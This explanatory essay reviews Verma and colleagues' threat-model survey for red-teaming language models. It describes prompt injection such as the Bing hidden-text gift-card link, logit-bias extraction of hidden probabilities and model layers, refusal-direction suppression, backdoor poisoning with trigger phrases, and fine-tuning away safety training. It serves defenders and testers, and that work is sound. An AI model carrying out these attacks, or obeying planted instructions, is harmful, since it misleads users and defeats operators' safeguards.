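# Verma et al.'s Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models

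## What the survey is and the terms it uses

*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024), by Verma, Krishna and colleagues, surveys attacks on large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its main proposal is to group attacks by entry point, the part of the system through which an attack gets in, and to order the groups by how much access the attacker needs. The groups range from attacks through the text box that any user can type into to attacks on the model's training data and training process. The survey is written for practitioners, so it then catalogues defences and lists recommendations for people who test these systems.

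Apurv Verma and nine co-authors, at Bloomberg, Harvard University and the New Jersey Institute of Technology, posted the survey as a preprint in July 2024. A revised version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in May 2025 (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2025). The team changed the attack classes between the two versions, and the journal version is now the standard text.

Both versions are what computer security researchers call a systematization of knowledge, a paper that organises published findings and contains no new experiments. Any success rate in the survey therefore comes from somebody else's test, often of models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2 that are now several generations old.

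### The four stages of a model's life

Understanding the entry points requires knowing how a model is made, which Verma and colleagues describe in four standard stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a very large dataset, much of it text from the web, and gains a general command of language. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples, and it learns to treat a prompt as a request and answer it. In the third stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the model's responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to score responses as those people would, and training pushes the main model towards responses that score well. At this stage, developers do much of the work of getting the model to refuse dangerous requests.

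The last stage is deployment, when a company builds the finished model into a product such as an email assistant or a tool for summarising legal documents. The product often includes other parts, such as filters, a search system that fetches documents, external tools or further models. An application that combines such parts is called a compound system. Attackers can tamper with something at every stage. For example, an attacker might plant text on a web page that will end up in a training set, or on one that the finished product will read. Tests that cover only what users type into the chat window would miss both attacks.

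### Red-teaming, and how it differs from benchmark testing

Red-teaming means appointing a red team to play the attacker and try to break a system. A blue team defends the system and fixes the flaws the red team finds. Verma and colleagues date the practice to American military simulations of the 1960s, which tried to anticipate Soviet moves. That date fits the name better than the practice, which *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces to the war games of the Prussian army in the early nineteenth century. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues report still older roots in warfare and religion, though they agree that the US military was using the term by the 1960s, with red for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States.

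The survey cites a slightly odd source for the origin of red-teaming, Averch and Lavin's RAND Corporation memorandum *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (1964). Averch and Lavin used three gaming experiments to study how people make decisions in a crisis and how closely decisions in a game resemble real ones. Looking for weaknesses in a particular defence came later, as the method spread to computer security, airport security and eventually machine learning.

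A 2023 US presidential executive order on AI mentioned red-teaming eight times and defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer and colleagues found this definition vague because it leaves open which flaws to look for, who should look for them and what should happen to the results. They reviewed six exercises run by companies and others, along with 104 research papers, and found no shared meaning of the term. In some exercises crowdworkers spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while in two others testing went on for six or seven months before release. Feffer and colleagues also drew up questions that any exercise should answer, including what the threat model is and what access the testers have. Verma and colleagues offer their scheme as an answer to some of these questions.

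Red-teaming differs from benchmarking. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, so anyone can run it on several models and compare the scores. Verma and colleagues compare running a benchmark to running unit and regression tests, which software engineers repeat after every change to confirm that old functions still work. They compare red-teaming to discovering a new bug and writing a test for it. Microsoft's red team made the same distinction in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), where one of the eight lessons is that AI red-teaming is not safety benchmarking.

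Some evidence suggests that the difference is real. In all six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, the red team found harmful behaviour that earlier, more systematic evaluations seemed to have missed, though six cases from public reports are a small and self-selected sample. Red teaming also had a weakness, as the researchers noticed that testers with little time tended to go back to whatever kind of harm was easiest to produce. A red team can leave a whole area untested without anyone noticing, whereas a benchmark at least covers the items on its list.

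In practice, red-teaming and benchmarking overlap. A researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined 23 resources for AI red-teaming and found that many work like benchmarks, with a ready-made set of prompts and a fixed assumption about who the attacker is. Such tools are convenient and process many tests at once, but they may miss behaviour that emerges only over a long conversation or against an attacker who adapts. By the survey's analogy, a team that only runs one of these tools has done regression testing, even if it calls the work red-teaming. Regression testing is still worth doing, because a fix can be too narrow or can fail in the next version of the model. An attack that a red team has found once makes a good permanent test.

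### Threat models and kinds of access

A threat model describes what an attacker can reach, what they can do there and what they want. Verma et al. define it as the risks a model is being evaluated for and the actions and information available to the attacker, and they add the attacker's goals.

CSET illustrates the idea of a threat model with a bank vault. A bank that fears burglars will give its red team lockpicks and rope. If it fears someone who might persuade an employee to open the vault, personnel files would be more useful to the team, and lockpicks might give it away. If the bank chooses lockpicks and the vault stays shut, it has learned only about its security against burglars, and if it forgets which test it ran, it will feel safer than it is. The threat model therefore limits what a test can show, and it also determines what counts as a failure.

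A threat model for a language model depends largely on what access the attacker has. With black-box access, an attacker can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's internals. Ordinary chatbot users have this kind of access. Programmers who use the model's programming interface (API) have it too, but they can send thousands of queries automatically and may be able to adjust settings that the chat window hides. Transparent access means being able to see or change the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, or its internal activity as it runs. Most of the literature calls this white-box access, as did the survey's preprint, but the journal version uses "transparent". Anyone who downloads an open model has transparent access to it. For a closed commercial model, the developer's staff have it, and an outsider would normally have to steal the weights.

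### Deciding what counts as harm

A red team also needs to know what counts as harmful output, which is hard to define because it depends on how the model is used. An invented fact can be useful in a novel but damaging in a legal brief. Verma and colleagues suggest starting from the acceptable-use policies that AI companies publish and from existing lists of risks, eight of which they collect in a table, and then adding whatever the field of use requires. A financial firm, for example, may want its assistant not to give investment advice, which a general list of harms is unlikely to mention. Intent makes harm harder still to define, because a security engineer and a criminal might both ask for the same encryption code. A model can also do damage by confidently stating a falsehood when nobody meant any harm.

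The survey cites earlier work for the rule that testers should define the risks before they start. One of those sources, *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper, Lin and colleagues, 2023), supports a more careful version of the rule. Its testers first sample the model's outputs to see what it tends to do, then settle on a definition and a measure of bad behaviour, and only then attack. Casper, Lin and colleagues argue that red-teaming would add little if a team could recognise every failure in advance, because the developer could just filter those outputs.

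The researchers tried the method on a version of GPT-3, aiming to make it state falsehoods. People labelled 20,000 of the model's own statements. After looking at the outputs, the researchers added "neither" to the labels "true" and "false", to cover opinions, vague claims and obscure ones. They trained a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) on those labels, then trained a second model to write prompts whose answers the classifier would mark as false. These prompts drew out statements on American politics that resembled misinformation. For comparison, the researchers repeated the attack with a classifier trained on an existing dataset of true and false claims. This time the prompt-writing model learned to produce toxic nonsense, which the classifier marked as false, so the attack counted as a success even though it had found no real falsehoods.

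So red-teamers have to settle the definition before they attack, and they should know something about the model before they settle it. Verma and colleagues make a similar point when they compare taxonomy-guided red-teaming, which starts from a list of risks, with taxonomy-free red-teaming, in which testers attack first and describe the risks afterwards. They suggest that combining the two can catch risks that existing lists omit.

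The survey also borrows a distinction between two kinds of risk from Feffer and colleagues. They call a risk consentive when people agree on what it is and how dangerous it is, so that nobody needs context to judge it. Their examples include leaks of private information and material for phishing, which uses fraudulent messages to trick people into giving up passwords. A dissentive risk is one whose definition or seriousness people dispute. They put hate speech in this category, along with instructions for building a bomb, because some people would find an answer acceptable in some settings. The researchers say that real risks lie on a spectrum between the two.

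A company that trains its staff to spot phishing needs sample phishing messages, so even a standard example of a consentive risk can depend on context.

The survey itself seems to use the distinction inconsistently. Verma and colleagues write that current safety datasets and benchmarks mostly cover consentive risks and neglect context-dependent ones. Feffer and colleagues had found nearly the reverse in research papers. Of the 104 they counted, 69 studied dissentive risks, 19 consentive risks, 14 both and two neither, and they complained that the field was devoting too much effort to disputed harms. The two claims could both be true, since one is about datasets and the other about papers, but more likely Verma and colleagues have started using "consentive" for any plainly harmful request, including bomb-making, even though the definition they repeat makes bomb-making a dissentive risk. They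 give no count of their own. To tell which kind of risk existing tests neglect, a tester needs to know which definition is being used.

### What the survey leaves out

Verma and colleagues exclude conventional software exploits, malware hidden in the platforms that AI developers use, and attacks on vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The journal version also excludes attempts to evade watermarks, the hidden marks that identify text as machine-made. Verma and colleagues refer readers to other literature on bias, fairness and legal questions.

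These are reasonable limits for a survey that is already long, but two of them leave gaps. Verma et al. expected attackers to start hiding instructions in images. Deployed products also have ordinary software weaknesses, and Microsoft's team reported in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that language models amplify existing security risks as well as introducing new ones. A red team that used the survey as its complete checklist would cover mostly the new risks.

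### From the preprint to the journal version

The preprint had six classes of attack: jailbreak, direct, infusion, inference-time, training-time and compound systems. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to ignore its safety training or the application's instructions. The preprint's jailbreak class included only those that people write by hand, while automated versions counted as direct attacks. Verma and colleagues remarked that, under this division, a tester who ran successful prompts through a synonym-substitution service would need a category that did not yet exist.

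The journal version groups manual and automated jailbreaks together under direct attacks, which now cover every attack that works through the model's external interfaces. Its main figure has four classes: direct, infusion, inference and training attacks. The text still has a passage on compound systems, but the figure has no branch for them.

The journal version still keeps the old division between the user's text box and the API in its new table of attacker capabilities, which therefore has five rows. A second new table lists what attackers might want at each of the same five points, from damaging a company's reputation through its chat window to planting a lasting backdoor (hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on) during training. The journal version also replaces the preprint's six recommendations with nine, including new advice to record the harmless requests that a model wrongly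 refuses.

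## The case for sorting attacks by the access they need

Verma and colleagues order their five entry points by the access an attacker must already have, so that defenders can work out who is able to try each attack and can protect the most exposed points first.

A law firm might rent a model through an API and build a document-search assistant on it. Anyone who uses the assistant can attack it through the text box. Anyone who can get a document into the firm's collection, including the other side in a lawsuit, can attack the search system. Almost nobody can reach the model's weights, which are on the developer's computers. The firm can use these differences in access to decide where to begin, even before it knows of any jailbreaks. A list of harms such as privacy leaks and hate speech would show what might go wrong, but not which part of the system to repair.

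Sorting attacks by access also helps with staffing. Verma and colleagues suggest that journalists, ethicists and lawyers can test the text box, because this takes no programming and their knowledge of their own fields is useful. Tests through the API need people who can write code.

Risk also depends on how much damage an attack would do, though, not only on ease of access. At a November 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, a working group described two ways to decide what to defend. One is to find the easiest path an attacker could take (the weakest-link view), and the other is to add up the risk over every feasible path (the full attack-surface view). The seminar report by Günnemann, Laskov and colleagues, *Security and Privacy of Large Language Models*, treats the two as complementary, and the group's own method starts from what each failure would cost the business.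 Sorting by access works well for the weakest-link view but is less helpful with attacks that would be ruinous though hard to carry out.

### The five entry points and the attacker's goals

The table below combines the capabilities and goals that Verma and colleagues list for each entry point, with one example of each.

| Entry point | Access needed | What the attacker can do | Likely goal | Example |
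|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Application input | A user's text box | Write deceptive requests; override the application's instructions | Harmful output; damage to a company's reputation | A user presents a forbidden request as fiction |
| 2. API | A programmer's account | Send queries in bulk; change generation settings; exploit side channels | Copying the service; extracting weights or training data | An attacker works out hidden probabilities from a bias setting |
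| 3. In-context data | Control over something the application retrieves or calls | Plant instructions in pages or documents; tamper with examples or tools | Misinformation; control of applications that use the data | Hidden text on a web page changes a chatbot's answer |
| 4. Model internals | The weights and the running model | Alter internal activity, decoding or the tokenizer | Direct control of the output | An attacker suppresses the activity linked to refusals |
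| 5. Training process | Training data, training code, or weights and heavy computing | Poison data; fine-tune away safety training; search for adversarial prompts | Lasting, hidden control | An attacker plants a trigger phrase in the training data |

Far more people can attack a model through the text box than through any other route. Entrants in one competition, HackAPrompt, submitted more than 600,000 adversarial prompts to try to make three models print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. A prompt can also affect systems outside the conversation. Verma and colleagues describe a test on a mock food-delivery service whose assistant could call internal functions, for example to check whether an order qualified for a refund. When the testers asked for a full description of those functions, the assistant gave it to them. It also passed users' text to the database unchecked, which allowed a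 conventional database attack.

Verma and colleagues group attackers' goals under four headings borrowed from Papernot and colleagues (2018): confidentiality, integrity, availability and privacy. Attacks on confidentiality target the owner's secrets, such as the model's weights or an application's hidden instructions. Attacks on privacy target users' data or sensitive material from the training set. Attacks on integrity, which include most jailbreaks, aim to produce wrong or harmful output. Attacks on availability make the service slow, poor or unreachable, for instance by using up its computing capacity.

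A defender needs to know both an attacker's entry point and their goal, because attackers can pursue the same goal through several entry points. Someone who wants an application's hidden instructions might persuade the model to reveal them through the text box, or might be able to calculate them with API access.

### How one API setting leaked hidden information

A language model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word) by giving every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Many APIs have let programmers add a number, called the logit bias, to a chosen token's score, for example to keep a word out of the output. Attackers could use this setting to work out the probabilities even where the provider hid them.

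The attacker first sets the model to output the highest-scoring token every time, then raises the bias on another token until the model outputs that one instead. A binary search, which halves the remaining range with each query, quickly finds the bias needed. If it is 4.6, the token's original score was 4.6 below the top token's, so its probability is e^-4.6 times the top token's, or about 1% of it. Once the attacker has done this for every token, they can calculate all the probabilities from these ratios, because the probabilities add up to 1. Verma and colleagues take the method from Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), *Language Model Inversion*.

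The number of queries grows with the vocabulary because each token needs its own search. With a maximum bias of 100 and a precision of one millionth, each search takes 27 queries, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens needs about 2.7 million queries for a single set of probabilities. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, give 800,000 for the same case, apparently because they used a base-ten logarithm instead of the base-two logarithm that a search by halving requires. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that a search that tests many tokens at once needs only about 3.7 queries per token.

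Finlayson and colleagues found another way to reduce the number of scores an attacker has to measure, based on how most models are built. In its last step, a model multiplies a list of numbers, the hidden state, by a fixed matrix to produce the scores. The hidden state is much shorter than the vocabulary. They estimated that GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden state has about 4,096 numbers, while its vocabulary has some 100,000 tokens. Only about 4,096 of the scores are therefore independent, a restriction known as the softmax bottleneck. An attacker who has learned how the scores depend on one another can measure about 4,096 of them and calculate the rest.

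For an API that shows the five most likely tokens with their probabilities, this cuts the calls per output from 20,000 to about 800. The attacker must first collect thousands of full outputs by the slow method, at an estimated cost of $410, but one person could do that and share the result.

The bottleneck also allowed Carlini and colleagues to steal part of a model. With OpenAI's permission, they used the bias setting and the visible probabilities to recover the entire final layer of two older models, ada and babbage, for under $20. The copy was nearly identical to the original, apart from a mathematical transformation that cannot be determined from the outputs. They estimated that recovering the same layer of one GPT-3.5 Turbo model would cost about $2,000. They saw no immediate practical use for a stolen layer, but nobody had previously extracted such precise information from a deployed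 model.

Leaked probabilities can also expose hidden prompts. Even the probabilities of very unlikely tokens carry information about the preceding text, and a second model can learn to reconstruct that text from them. Verma and colleagues call this a "more sure-fire method" of stealing prompts than jailbreaking. Later results are more mixed. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, recovered 60% of hidden coding prompts word for word from Llama 2 Chat, compared with 17% for the best earlier method, but only 13% of a set of conversational prompts. On the base version of Llama 2, which has had no chat training, their method recovered 48% of the coding prompts, while the best of the simple requests to reveal the prompt recovered 62%.

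Verma and colleagues list three remedies from Finlayson and colleagues. A provider can stop showing probabilities, but the bias search still works without them, though more slowly. It can remove the bias setting, which would block every known way of recovering the full probabilities but would also take a useful control away from honest programmers. Or it can switch to a model design without the bottleneck, which means training a new model.

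OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. According to Verma and colleagues, by 2025 most providers and OpenAI's latest models no longer offered the bias setting. In late 2026, according to OpenAI's API reference, *Create chat completion*, the available settings differed between models, particularly for newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, listed both logit bias and token probabilities as unsupported on reasoning models in 2025. A developer on OpenAI's forum described having to stop requesting probabilities when moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5-mini, in a thread titled *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* OpenAI plans to shut GPT-4o down in January 2027. The leak seems to be disappearing at OpenAI along with the older models.

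Software for running open models still offers the bias setting, and researchers are still finding leaks in it. In exact arithmetic, the search reveals only the differences between scores, because adding 5 to every score would change neither the probabilities nor the winner. But in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) used rounding errors to recover the original scores too. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and in the common format Chen and Gong studied, the gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at each power of two.

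Two tokens with scores of 30 and 28 have the same probabilities as two with scores of 29.875 and 27.875, but an attacker can tell the pairs apart by adding the same biases to each. The biases bring both tokens close to 32 and leave the second a tiny fraction ahead. The first pair's sums land at 32, where the spacing between representable numbers becomes coarser, and rounding removes the second token's lead. The other pair's sums stay below 32, where the spacing is finer, so the second token stays ahead and the model outputs a different token than it does for the first pair.

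Chen and Gong proved that an attacker who knows roughly where the scores lie can recover a pair of them exactly with at most 52 queries. An extended version of the method succeeded on all 128 test inputs in each of three popular serving programs, though with a very small model. They also proposed a fix that adds little overhead: subtract the largest score from all the others before adding the bias.

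### Side channels

The rounding leak is a side channel, meaning information escapes through an ordinary design choice. Verma and colleagues group side channels with direct attacks, and the softmax bottleneck is one of their examples.

Cleaning the training data can also leak information. Developers routinely remove duplicates, which improves the model and makes it less likely to repeat private text. But this makes one document's inclusion depend on another's. If two documents are nearly identical and the filter keeps only one, evidence that the model trained on the first suggests that it did not train on the second. Debenedetti and colleagues, whose work Verma and colleagues summarise, showed that an attacker could use such links to find out with high confidence whether a particular item was in the training data. That alone can be a serious leak, for instance if the training data consists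 of the records of patients with one disease. Filters that stop a product from reproducing copyrighted training text can leak in a similar way, since a blocked passage was probably in the training data.

Some side channels let one user interfere with another. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, and a router sends each token to the ones that suit it. Providers process requests from several users together, and each sub-network may have room for only a limited number of tokens. An attacker's request can fill the sub-networks that best suit another user's tokens and push those tokens into worse ones, so the other user gets a poorer answer to an ordinary prompt.

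### Prompt injection and the Bing case

In-context data is everything an application gives the model besides the user's message, such as search results, retrieved documents and worked examples. All of it reaches the model as text, which makes information hard to distinguish from instructions.

Verma and colleagues illustrate the danger with a case from 2023. A user asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot for the best films of 2022, and the answer included a fraudulent link that promised an Amazon gift card. One of the web pages Bing had retrieved contained instructions in white text, which the model could read but a human reader could not see. Microsoft later warned website owners that it might demote or remove pages containing such text.

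The term "prompt injection" is used for two different attacks. In direct prompt injection, the user types an instruction meant to override the application's own, typically by telling the model to ignore what came before. In indirect prompt injection, as in the Bing case, somebody else hides the instruction in material that the application will retrieve. Verma and colleagues group direct injection with jailbreaks, as attacks made through the text box, and call indirect injection an "infusion attack". The distinction matters to defenders because the user is the attacker in a direct injection but usually the victim in an indirect one, where a filter that checks only the user's message will find nothing wrong.

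A more recent example comes from academic peer review. Many conferences forbid or restrict the use of language models to write reviews, and researchers have proposed hiding instructions in submitted papers to catch reviewers who break the rules. A reviewer who gives the paper to a chatbot also passes on the hidden instruction, which can leave a sign in the review that a chatbot was used. Günnemann and colleagues report a seminar discussion in which participants thought reviewers could easily get around this once they knew about it. The mechanism is the same as in the Bing case, and an author could also use it to request a favourable review. At the same seminar, the security researcher Ilia Shumailov described prompt injection as pervasive and exploitable in practice.

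The Bing case also complicates Verma and colleagues' claim that attackers typically need more skill and resources as they move from the first entry point to the fifth. Putting white text on a web page takes far less skill than extracting probabilities through an API, which ranks lower on their scale. A company whose product searches the open web should probably treat attacks through in-context data as urgently as attacks through the text box.

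### Attacks on the model itself

Verma and colleagues separate the fourth and fifth entry points, which both lie inside the system the developer controls, by the kind of computation an attack needs. When a model answers a question, it makes a forward pass, a calculation through its layers from input to output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how much each weight contributed to an error so that the training program can adjust the weights. Inference attacks interfere only with the forward pass, while training attacks involve both passes.

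One inference attack exploits a finding by Arditi and colleagues, who studied 13 open chat models and traced refusals to a single direction in each model's internal activity. An attacker who suppresses that direction while the model runs can stop it from refusing. This takes much less computing power than retraining, leaves the weights unchanged, and doesn't require the attacker to disguise the request.

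An attack can count as a training attack even if the weights never change. For example, some attackers run backward passes through a frozen model to find the prompt wording most likely to produce a harmful answer. Poisoning fits this definition a little awkwardly, because the attacker only supplies bad data and the developer trains the model on it.

Verma and colleagues expect attacks at the last two entry points to come mainly from insiders and state agencies. That is reasonable for a closed model, but anyone can download an open model, so those entry points are nearly as exposed as the first.

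### The highest-access rule

Many attacks need one kind of access to prepare and another to carry out. Verma and colleagues therefore distinguish a planning phase from an execution phase and classify each attack by the highest level of access it needs in either phase.

An attacker might slip examples into a training set that teach the model to drop its safeguards whenever a certain phrase appears. This planning phase requires access to the training data, the fifth entry point. In the execution phase, perhaps months later, the attacker types the phrase into the finished product's text box, the first entry point. Under the rule, this is a training attack, even though its last step looks like an ordinary user message.

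The classification makes sense for prevention. The developer might have stopped the attack by checking where the training data came from, but would not have known which phrase to filter for in the text box. A red team that treated the backdoor like any other jailbreak would probably spend its time on the wrong part of the system.

However, the rule sorts attacks by the access needed to create them, and using one may take much less. If the trigger phrase leaks, anyone with access to the text box can use it, and a defender who assumed that only an insider could carry out a "training attack" would then underestimate the danger. Verma and colleagues raise the same concern about adversarial prompts that attackers discover with full access to a model and then publish. It is safer to record the access needed to create an attack separately from the access needed to use it.

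## Other ways to sort attacks, and where they part from this one

Verma and colleagues divide earlier surveys into those that sort attacks by the harm they cause and those that sort them by method. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts attacks by the attacker's objective, and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, sorts them by the steps of an intrusion.

### Harm, technique, objective and intrusion steps

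Verma et al. grant that sorting attacks by harm serves policy makers, who mostly need to know what damage a model could do. A regulator worried about leaked medical records cares much less whether the leak starts in a text box or in a retrieved document. In 2021 Laura Weidinger and colleagues divided the risks of language models into six broad areas, including discrimination, misinformation and malicious use. Some of these harms need no attacker. Sorting by harm can also expose weaknesses that sorting by entry point would hide. Verma et al. cite a study in which reward models treated the exposure of personal information as less harmful than malicious use or hateful content. However, harm categories often overlap, as Lin, Mu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Against The Achilles' Heel*.

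A list of techniques is more useful to people who build defences, because they need to detect what an attacker is doing to the model. Feffer and colleagues used four categories: brute force, brute force with AI help, algorithmic search and targeted attacks on part of a model. Lin and colleagues, who surveyed 129 papers, traced each technique to an ability the model gained in training. For example, a model that learned to continue text tends to continue an opening written for it, even a harmful one, and a model that learned many languages may understand a request in a language that its safety training barely covered. If this is right, defenders can classify a new jailbreak by the ability it exploits, and the same categories should work for models that handle images.

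Some evidence suggests that technique labels help detect jailbreaks. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2026) argue that harm labels offer little help with long conversations, where each message can look innocent until the last. They had 48 students attack a small Italian model for two hours each, then sorted the resulting 1,364 conversations into seven families of technique, such as impersonation and persuasion. They showed GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful attacks and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. GPT-5 caught 65.9% of them unaided and 78.0% when its instructions included the list of techniques. But all 91 conversations were real attacks, so the test could not show whether the list also made GPT-5 suspect more innocent users. Even with the list, GPT-5 correctly identified only about a quarter of the techniques at the broadest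 level.

The index of NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), groups attacks on generative AI under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse, with a separate heading for supply-chain attacks. The best argument for this taxonomy is that an organisation often knows what it has to protect long before it knows how attackers will get in. A hospital can look under privacy and find attacks on training data, hidden prompts and connected resources together, although they enter through different parts of the system. Verma and colleagues have no counterpart to misuse among their four goals, and they count a jailbreak that produces harmful text as an attack on integrity. Two of the NIST co-authors, writing for Cisco, describe misuse as turning the model's abilities to the attacker's malicious ends. A separate heading for misuse seems useful, because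 a model can write a convincing phishing message without malfunctioning.

Real intrusions usually take several steps, and a defender who misses one can still catch the next. MITRE's ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, follows the model of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on computer networks. ATLAS lists tactics, the attacker's goals at each step, and techniques, the ways of achieving them. According to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, the November 2025 version had 16 tactics, 42 case studies and 84 techniques, up from 66 techniques a month earlier. Such counts go out of date fast. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that ATLAS has since moved to monthly releases. They also describe playbooks for rehearsing attacks, starting with prompt injection against a company's chatbot. Verma and colleagues classed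 an early version of ATLAS with the surveys of methods and found that it mainly reflected a security researcher's point of view, which is an advantage for a company that already employs security researchers.

A red team could use any of these schemes alongside entry points, so most of the differences are a matter of convenience, but two are real disagreements.

### Does the access an attack needs show who can mount it?

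Verma and colleagues expect mainly insiders and states to attack a model's internals and training. The skill and computing power these attacks can require partly support that view. An attacker who steers a model by altering its internal activity has to know which patterns of activity matter. Searching for adversarial prompts with full access to a model takes so much computing power that Verma and colleagues expect mainly internal red teams and dedicated researchers to do it. Poisoning can also be difficult. In one experiment on a model with 13 billion parameters (weights), researchers had to corrupt about 5% of the human-feedback data before a universal backdoor survived the whole training process.

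The argument is weaker for training data that comes from the public web. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) showed that an attacker needs little access to tamper with such data. Developers often train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but a snapshot keeps whatever was on the page when it was copied. The researchers reverse-engineered the snapshot process and could predict when it would reach a given page, so an attacker could make a harmful edit just before then.

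Verma and colleagues think a state is more likely to carry out this attack than a rival stock trader or a hostile journalist, because it takes planning and technical expertise. They may be right, but a research team has already worked out how to time the edits and published the method, and anyone can edit most Wikipedia pages. The same team calculated that spending $60 on expired web domains, which a hobbyist could easily afford, would have given them control of 0.01% of either of two large image datasets.

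Whether such small shares matter depends on how much poisoned data an attack needs. Zhang and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data of several models and tried four kinds of attack. Three still had a measurable effect after the models were later trained to be helpful and safe. The exception was the attack meant to make the models comply with harmful requests. But 0.1% of a modern training set is a lot of text, and an attacker who needed a fixed percentage would have to plant more of it for larger models.

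In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the percentage of poisoned training text may be the wrong measure. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each on an amount of text suited to its size. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each of which joined ordinary text to a trigger phrase and a run of gibberish. A successful backdoor made the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. A hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text,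 some 600 times less than the share Zhang and colleagues used.

This is probably the best evidence against assigning training attacks only to insiders and states, since almost anyone could write 250 web pages. But the evidence has large gaps. Gibberish output is easy to plant and of little use to most attackers. Nobody knows whether the number of documents needed stays constant for models far larger than 13 billion parameters, or for subtler behaviour such as writing insecure code. The researchers also put the documents into the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past a developer's selection and filtering.

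Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because it requires some control over training, but they describe several cases of outsiders poisoning real systems. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016. Around the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to try to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Both systems were designed to keep learning from what strangers sent them, which gave strangers access to the training data. A language model that learns only in occasional, curated training runs is harder to poison.

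Paid fine-tuning services gave outsiders another way to attack closed models. A customer can upload examples and train a private version of a model without seeing its weights. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that 10 to 100 harmful examples could undo a model's safety training, and that even harmless training data could weaken it. That same year, Zhan and colleagues removed GPT-4's safeguards with 340 examples produced with weaker models, and reported a 95% success rate. Verma and colleagues class these as training attacks, although the attacker needed only a customer account and some examples.

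Both results concern models that are now old, and providers often screen customers' training data, but harmful data can still get through. Verma and colleagues cite Virus, a 2025 method that optimises harmful examples until they pass the filter and still damage the model's safety training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, March 2026) still lists monitoring of fine-tuning services among the tools for managing AI risk.

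An attacker with an open model doesn't need a service. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They write that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this harder. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues stripped the safety training from Llama 2 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, for under $200 each on a single graphics processor. Casper and colleagues also cite estimates that the best open models are only 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

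This counts only partly against Verma and colleagues, however, because somebody who alters a downloaded model changes only their own copy. They can use that copy to cause harm or pass it on to others, but this doesn't change the copy that a bank runs on its own servers. To change the bank's copy, they would still need an insider, a break-in or a way to get the altered version into the bank's supply chain. So the prediction about insiders holds up better for attacks on somebody else's system than for misuse of a model in general.

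The link between access and attacker also fails because powerful organisations can do a lot with ordinary access. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, so it requires only the ability to send questions and collect answers. The practice is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

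Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors. Verma and colleagues allow for this kind of attack. They list building a replica service as a goal of attackers who use the API, and they mention states that might extract a closed model's parameters to create a rival. But a defender who read their scale as a ranking of attackers would expect amateurs at the API and could miss a large, well-funded operation.

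On present evidence, only insiders and people able to steal a closed model's weights can carry out attacks that require them. Far more people could carry out attacks that require access to training data, and almost anyone could carry out those that require only API access. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, argue that a taxonomy must separate the part of the system under attack from the attacker's capability, and they describe attackers in a separate table. One of their examples is an attacker who starts as an ordinary user, poisons a public web page, waits for an AI agent to retrieve it and then uses the agent to gain further access. *Securing Educational LLMs* (2025) instead grades attacks by how much expertise and inside knowledge they require.

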